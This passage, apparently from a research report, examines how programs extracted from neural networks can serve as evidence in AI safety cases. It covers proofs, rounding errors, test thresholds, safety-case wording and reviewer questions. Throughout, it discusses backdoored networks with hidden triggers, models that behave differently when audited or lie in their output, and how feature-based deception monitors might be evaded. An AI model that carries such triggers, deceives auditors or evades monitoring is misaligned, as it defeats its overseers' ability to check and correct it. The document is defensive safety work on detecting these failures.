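Papazov and colleagues prove that the network behaves like the machine under these conditions, but they have only measurements, not a proof, to support the claim that the mixture stays within ε on inputs of every length. With extra training, the probabilities of unintended states fell to about 10⁻⁷ and eventually far lower, but never to exactly zero. Even probabilities this small could matter in a long calculation. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes about 50 million steps. If the mixture drifted by 10⁻⁷ at each step and nothing corrected it, after ten million steps the drift could cancel out even the largest possible lead.

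Their other extraction method builds a state machine by grouping similar internal states from sample runs. To apply a proof about this machine to the network, they have to assume that no further run would change the machine. In one example, the machine stopped changing after 23 runs. This test result supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a rare trigger might not appear in any of the runs.

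Testing on longer inputs can't replace the missing proof. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for any two such machines, a length L such that agreement on all inputs up to L guarantees agreement on all longer ones. They also built faulty machines for binary addition and multiplication that behave correctly on every input of the lengths used in training but stop too early on some longer ones. Proving correctness on all short inputs would therefore not reveal the fault.

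For tasks like these, the simplest solution is to run the extracted machine in place of the network.

### The largest networks so far

The size of the network is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers proved about it and on which inputs.

| Work | Result | Inputs covered | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Lower bound on the trained network's accuracy | All 16.8 million | About 8,300 parameters |
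| Somani, direct proof | A circuit makes the same choice as a program | All 128 for each task | About 8,000 parameters |
| Somani, rebuilt network | A circuit in the rebuilt network makes the same choice as a program | 1,280 listed prompts | About the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) |
| Papazov and colleagues | The extracted machine is exact, and the network is too under unproved assumptions | Valid inputs of any length | 4,335 parameters for one that runs Turing machines |
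| Andric | Measured errors, with no proof about other inputs | Recorded prompts | Three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion parameters) |

The proofs about unmodified transformers only cover models of up to about 8,000 parameters. For the larger models, Somani had to change the network and Andric had to rely on measurements. A reviewer who reads that someone has "verified" or "certified" an extraction from a language model should therefore ask which of these results it resembles.

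### Gaps that remain after a proof

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Manino and colleagues show the difference with SoftSign, a function used in some networks that divides x by 1 + |x|. With exact numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result, but with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 15 gives 0.9375 and 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that SoftSign never decreases, though valid for exact numbers, would therefore not hold for the software.

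Rounding errors can also accumulate. Andric replaced blocks of TinyLlama with copies that had the same weights and differed only in how they did the arithmetic. The internal states differed by as much as 2.13, although the average quality of the predictions was almost identical. Somani found that two mathematically equivalent versions of a network gave noticeably different outputs with 16-bit numbers, but that the difference nearly disappeared at higher precision.

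One could try to verify the actual software, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading verification tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest of which were networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, the wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. A more practical approach is to prove that the margin between the top two answers is larger than any rounding error, as in the condition μ > ε + 2ρ. Somani's GPT-2-sized circuit seems to meet this condition easily. Its scores differed from the exact ones by about one part in a hundred million, and its choices would stay the same if every number in its last internal state changed by as much as 0.015. But Somani does not claim a proof for every kind of hardware.

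The domain may also leave out inputs that the network will receive in use. Somani's solver found that the circuit failed on an input outside the 1,280 listed prompts. This doesn't contradict the proof, but users would not know which prompts were on the list. If a safety case depends on a proof over X, the deployed system should therefore reject every input outside X. This is easy for a system that reads forms with fixed fields, but would defeat the purpose of a general assistant.

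A solver also can't find the trigger for an undetectable backdoor based on a digital signature, because it would have to forge the signature. We should expect the solver to run out of time on a network with such a backdoor, so reviewers should never treat a timeout as even weak evidence of agreement.

Finally, the proven property may be too narrow to rule out deception. A proof of agreement doesn't require a formal definition of deception, but it must cover every output through which the network could mislead someone. Somani's proofs cover only the choice between two tokens, such as single and double quotation marks, so a language model could satisfy them and still lie in the rest of its output.

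### Replacing proofs with heuristic estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest that accumulating errors might become manageable if researchers accepted estimates of what typically happens instead of proofs about the worst case. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, which proposes treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

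Suppose a network's best answer leads by 0.5, and simplifying the network introduces 100 small errors, each of which raises or lowers that lead by 0.01. In the worst case, all 100 errors lower the lead, by a total of 1, so we can't prove that the answer stays the same. But if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that the lead disappears is only about one in 3.5 million. Such an estimate could also account for what researchers understand about the network and assume independence only for the rest.

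This may be the only practical option for large models. If there is no short explanation of why the errors don't add up, there may be no short proof of it either. Requiring such a proof would then mean rejecting every explanation of a large network, including the good ones.

However, an estimate can be too low. If a trigger occurs on one input in 1,000 and makes all 100 errors point the same way, the true probability of losing the lead is at least one in 1,000, or about 3,500 times the estimate. Someone who knew about the trigger could correct the estimate, but the safety case is supposed to cover triggers that nobody knows about. The independence assumption is reasonable for ordinary noise and least reliable for a network that misbehaves under particular conditions, whether by someone's design or as a result of training.

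An estimate gives a probability under a stated distribution of inputs, so it can support a claim about how often a behavior occurs but not a claim that it never occurs. For example, an estimate might correctly show that random inputs almost never activate a signature backdoor, but someone with the key can still activate it.

The extrapolation method that Wu and Hilton used for rare outputs, which relies on independence, tended to err on the safe side in tests, but the networks tested had no planted triggers. A good next test would be to add triggers of known frequency to show how badly such estimates fail when the errors are not independent.

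## Setting the threshold and writing the argument

The fidelity threshold should come from how much harm people are willing to accept. The calculation is short, but its result is only as reliable as the assumptions about how the system will run and how its failures cause harm.

### From tolerated harm to a test

Suppose a company's network decides a million times a month whether to grant software a permission, such as access to customers' files. Company policy forbids certain grants. Researchers have extracted a program from the network, and an automatic checker has proved that the program never makes a forbidden grant. The company will keep running the network and wants to use the program as evidence that the network rarely makes forbidden grants.

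It first has to decide how rare they must be. Suppose it can accept one serious data leak every ten months from this source, and one forbidden grant in 100 leads to such a leak. It can then accept ten forbidden grants a month, or one per 100,000 decisions. In general,

q = B / (N · h),

where q is the tolerated rate of bad decisions, B is the tolerated number of harmful events per month, N is the number of decisions per month, and h is the chance that a bad decision leads to harm. Here B is 0.1, N is 1,000,000 and h is 0.01.

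The value of h is often little more than a guess. If one forbidden grant in ten led to a leak, q would fall to one in a million. The company must also divide B among all the ways a leak can happen. If careless employees account for half of B, q is halved.

The program never makes a forbidden grant, so the network's rate of forbidden grants is at most the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate must stay below 0.001%. By the rule of three, 300,000 independent samples without a disagreement support this at 95% confidence. The 90% match accuracy that Huang and colleagues required would allow up to 100,000 forbidden grants a month.

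A program that only just meets the threshold will almost certainly fail this test. Even a program that disagrees with the network on only one request in 500,000, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45% chance of at least one disagreement in 300,000 samples. The company can reduce this risk by planning a larger test that allows a few disagreements. Each plan below supports the same limit of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence.

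| Disagreements allowed | Samples needed | Chance that this program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 475,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 776,000 | 93% |

The company has to choose a plan before it sees any results. It can also count only the cases where the network grants a permission that the program refuses, because the program never makes a forbidden grant. Wrong refusals may still matter, for example if they block a security update, but they need their own threshold.

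The samples must also be independent. After an update, one popular application might send 50,000 nearly identical requests in an hour, so 300,000 consecutive requests could contain only a few thousand different situations. Drawing requests at random from several months of records is better. Because the comparison is automated, the company could even run both the network and the program on every recorded request. That would give the exact disagreement rate for those months, leaving only the uncertainty about whether future requests will resemble past ones.

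### Changing one condition at a time

**The requests change.** Suppose the company adopts a new kind of software that makes 2% of all requests. The test contained none of these requests, so the bound rises to about 2%, or 20,000 forbidden grants a month. The company should narrow the claim to the kinds of software it tested and send requests from other software to a person until it has tested those too.

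A milder change requires only a margin. If no request becomes more than three times as likely as it was in the test, the disagreement rate can at most triple, so 900,000 samples without a disagreement would still support the limit. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies cheap models that replace expensive experiments. It describes trust in such a model as a "measured, perishable relationship" between the model, a task and a deployment. Retraining or a change in the inputs ends that relationship, and the same is true of trust in an extracted program as evidence about a network.

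For some permissions, such as signing software updates, a single forbidden grant may be unacceptable. The safety argument must then claim that the system never makes one. No number of samples can support this claim, so the company needs a proof or a different system.

If a request consists of one of 200 permissions, one of 50 user roles, one of 40 software categories and a flag for whether the software is signed, there are 800,000 possible requests. The company can run the network on all of them and compare each answer with the policy, without using the program. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) takes this approach to certifying networks for aviation. It checks a network against a formal specification at every point of a discretised input space and relates the results to the objectives of the European aviation regulator, EASA. The guarantee covers only those points.

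If requests also contain free text, there are too many possible requests to check. The company should then deploy the program, either alone or with a veto over the network, so that the system refuses whenever the program does. This makes forbidden grants impossible, however accurately the program matches the network.

A veto would also have been a good idea in the original example. If the network and the program disagree on fewer than one request in 100,000, the veto changes at most about ten decisions a month. The fidelity that makes the program useful as evidence also lets it serve as a safeguard with little disruption, so a company that uses it only as evidence should explain why.

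Suppose someone suspects that the network has a trigger. For example, a supplier of training data may have taught it to grant every permission to software with a certain string in its name. Recorded requests probably don't contain the string, so we would expect a test on them to find no problem whether or not the trigger exists. An attacker could also send the string as often as they liked, so its past frequency doesn't predict its future frequency.

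The company should drop the sampling argument for this threat. The veto still works if the checker's proof covers requests with unusual names. If the network has to run without a veto, only a proof over all possible requests would be enough.

If the company retrains the network, the proof about the program is still valid because the program hasn't changed, but the evidence that the program agrees with the network is out of date. If the new network differs from the old one on 0.1% of requests, the bound rises from 0.001% to 0.101%, the sum of the two disagreement rates.

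The company should limit the existing claim to the old version of the network and compare the new version with the same program on 300,000 fresh samples. It needs to extract a new program only if this test fails, or if the safety case includes claims about the network's mechanisms. Each retest is another chance for an unfaithful version to pass, so a company that retrains often should test at 99% confidence, which takes about 460,000 samples per version.

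A supplier may also change a model without telling the company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a system's owner then can't assume that the version it assessed is the one in use. If the supplier won't keep the version unchanged, the company should give the program a veto or drop the argument.

**The program is too long to review.** A checker verified the proof about forbidden grants, so the program's length doesn't affect it. But people have to judge some properties by reading the program, such as whether it treats requests differently when an auditor is watching. Suppose reviewers understand 1,900 of the program's 2,000 lines, including how they interact, and find nothing wrong. The program can then violate the property only when one of the other 100 lines runs. If that happens on 0.2% of requests, the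 review shows that the program violates the property on at most 0.2% of requests. That bound is 200 times the tolerated rate in the example.

The company can narrow the claim to what a checker can prove, or extract a shorter program and measure its fidelity from scratch. If neither is possible, it should drop the claim that depends on someone reading the program.

The safety argument should also include a record of what nobody understood. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. They also ask for a demonstration that any simplification in a safety case is "true enough" for the decision. An extracted program is such a simplification, and the calculation from q is one way to decide what counts as true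 enough. The method is still provisional. The researchers have tried it on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument of a book, but have not yet used its tests to find out how well real decision-makers understand a case.

### What published safety-case work asks for

There seems to be no published fidelity threshold for using an extracted program in a safety case, but researchers have proposed using other evidence from inside a network. Lee, Zhu and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence, with others such as formal methods and field data. They expect the families to overlap, as mechanistic evidence and formal methods would for an extracted program with a formal proof.

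The interpretability sketch that Anthropic published in 2024 imagines developers who can't rule out that their model is capable of sabotage. The developers use sparse autoencoders to find features in every layer, pick out those related to deception or harmful plans, and end any session in which a feature of high concern becomes active. To show that this works, they would need several kinds of evidence:

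- In three models with planted misbehaviour, features of concern are active whenever the model misbehaves, and switching them off prevents it.
- The developers have estimated how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and have learned their features from enough data to include one that small.
- When the developers alter the model's internal activity to convince it that nobody is monitoring it, it doesn't behave worse.
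- A red team that knows the method, but not the particular features, fails to build a misaligned model that escapes detection.

The developers also never train the model on the features, because that could teach it to avoid activating them. Users of extracted programs should likewise avoid adjusting a network until its extracted program looks harmless, because the network may only learn to behave in ways that the extraction method misses.

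The sketch assumes that harmful reasoning activates a recognisable set of features that are rarely active otherwise, which may be false. A feature for intending harm might also be active when the model writes about Voldemort, and the model's representations might change during a long conversation. Anthropic also considers missing features hard to deal with, especially if someone has planted a backdoor through the training data. It warns that real misalignment may not resemble planted misalignment. It concludes that none of its three sketches fully succeeds and sets no target for acceptable risk.

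The acceptable rate depends heavily on the use. In another of the sketches, Anthropic considers a model that grades evaluations of other models and is deceptive 1% of the time. This could change an evaluation's result by at most 1%, which may be acceptable. In the permission example, a 1% rate of forbidden grants would mean 10,000 a month.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with three kinds of internal evidence, each with a minimum result that someone independent sets in advance:

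- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. Given one prompt that does and one that doesn't, it must rank them correctly at least 95% of the time.
- Activation patching, which replaces activity inside the model to see what it causes, identifies the parts responsible. Disabling them must reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
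- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's signal or the responsible parts emerged during that training.

An outside verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment, with a fixed budget, and publishes the result even if it is a failure. Combining three methods makes it less likely that one misleading method will decide the outcome. Setting the minimum acceptable results outside the contract between developer and verifier makes them harder to lower later.

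But these minimum results aren't based on how much harm would be tolerated. The 95% figure draws on an earlier study, in which probes scored between 96% and 99.9%. The trial also tests for a behaviour that the model should have, so passing it wouldn't show that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the approach may fail. They want governments to narrow the claims that developers must support if outsiders can't reproduce the evidence, rather than accept weaker evidence for the same claims.

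Under one definition, a safety claim is "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the claim. The claim "the network contains no deceptive mechanism" would then be fragile even if the extracted program matched the network's outputs with 99.999% accuracy, because matching outputs is the wrong kind of evidence for it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed requests for supporting documents. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and judged that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real deployment.

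The reviewers ask developers for a definition of the system, a hazard log, numerical targets for reducing risk, a classification of how critical the system is, and an assessment of the remaining risk. They also ask for a plan that links each safety requirement to a test and states the required level of confidence. In the permission example, the hazard log and targets would justify the values of B and h, and the plan would justify testing at 95% confidence. Developers should also explain how they chose their thresholds. The reviewers note that DeepMind described some of the thresholds in its case as "somewhat arbitrary".

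A safety case should also state how long it is valid and what would end that period early, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a wider deployment. The external reviewers stress that evidence about one version doesn't guarantee anything about the next. A safety case that relies on an extracted program should therefore name the exact versions of the program and the network, and set a date for the next comparison.

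They add that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing outputs alone. Comparing a network's outputs with a program's is a test of this kind, so the method in the permission example is reasonable when the risk is a data leak every ten months, but not when it is a catastrophe. The safety case for a catastrophic risk would need a proof, a system that runs the program itself, or other strong safeguards.

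OpenAI has more recently adopted safety cases too. In September 2026, it published guidelines for one stage of training. In them, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI's initial guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations, according to its *Research and releases* page. By November, the company listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026).

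### One layer or the whole case

OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. It says a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Barez and colleagues likewise treat interpretability as one method among many, partly because incomplete understanding can create false confidence.

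Additional safeguards can make the fidelity requirement much easier to meet. If a separate monitor stops nine out of ten forbidden grants, the network can make one per 10,000 decisions instead of one per 100,000, and 30,000 clean samples are enough. But that rate must hold for the forbidden grants this network makes. If the company tested the monitor on obvious violations and the network fails on strange requests, the monitor may stop far fewer.

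Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, both miss one case in 10,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, both miss about one in 900. An extracted program and a monitor could easily share such a cause if their developers tested both on the same recorded requests.

One reason to ask what each layer could support alone is that several weak pieces of evidence can look impressive together even if none of them addresses the failure that matters. Another is that different layers support different claims. Seth and Sankarapu point out that deployment controls limit risk only while they hold, whereas evidence from internals concerns the model itself. A sandbox can support the claim that a deceptive network would do little damage, but not the claim that the network isn't deceptive.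 If the safety case needs the second claim, evidence about the network has to be sufficient without the sandbox.

For large language models, it therefore seems better for the main claim to be about harm, with evidence from the program as one layer of support. Requiring the program to support the whole safety case would currently lead to either no case or an exaggerated one. However, the program can reasonably support a narrow claim alone when it has a veto and a checker has proved the relevant property. In the permission example, this is enough to show that the system never grants a forbidden permission. Other evidence must still show that the policy forbids the right things and that nobody can bypass the system.

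### Wording the result

A report on an extracted program should state five things:

- the measure, including what counts as agreement;
- the domain, meaning the inputs that the claim covers;
- the sample, including its size and how the testers chose it;
- the coverage, meaning which outputs and which parts of the program and network somebody examined;
- the residual, meaning what could still be wrong.

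For the permission example, the central paragraph might read:

> Version 4.2 of the network and version 7 of the program made the same decision, grant or refuse, on all 300,000 requests we drew at random from those recorded between January and March. With 95% confidence, they disagree on fewer than one in 100,000 such requests. A checker proved that the program never makes a grant that the policy forbids, but the network could still make up to ten forbidden grants a month where it disagrees with the program. We compared only the decisions, not the written reasons the network gives for them. We did not test new kinds of software, requests designed to fool the network, or later versions. Reviewers read all 240 lines of the program, looking for a branch that treats audited requests differently, and found none. Nobody examined the network's parameters.

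The written reasons are easy to forget, although the network could mislead its overseers through them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of using open language models to explain closed ones, found a related problem, which is that two models can make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input. It recommends checking a stand-in at the level of analysis people will use it for. A company that has compared only the program's decisions with the network's shouldn't present the program as an explanation of why the network makes them.

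Some common phrases claim more than the evidence supports:

| Avoid | Write |
|---|---|
| "The program matches the network 100%." | "We found no disagreement in 300,000 random requests." |
| "We are 95% sure that the network is safe." | "If the disagreement rate were one in 100,000 or higher, a test this clean would occur at most 5% of the time." |
| "The network is verified." | "A checker proved the property for the program. Agreement with the network rests on tests." |
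| "The explanation is 99% faithful." | "The explanation recovers 99% of the loss on this dataset, relative to this baseline." |
| "No deceptive mechanism exists." | "We found none within the examined part, which was the following." |

The last of these matters most, because readers tend to remember the conclusion and forget how much of the network the analysis covered. Stating that limit in the same sentence as the conclusion makes it harder to quote one without the other.

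### Questions for a reviewer

1. What exactly is the claim, and how much harm would one violation cause?
2. Will the network run, or the program, or both? If the program is faithful enough to serve as evidence, why not give it a veto?
3. How did the developers get from a tolerated level of harm to the threshold? Did they set it before they saw the results?
4. What did a checker prove about the program, and what did people judge by reading it?
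5. Where did the test inputs come from, and did the developers choose the final program before they drew them?
6. Which inputs and outputs did the comparison leave out, and what will the system do when it meets them?
7. Would this evidence look any different if the network had a trigger? Has the extraction method ever recovered a planted one?
8. Which versions does the case cover, and what would make it expire?
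9. If this evidence is wrong, which other safeguard would prevent the harm, and could the same cause defeat both?
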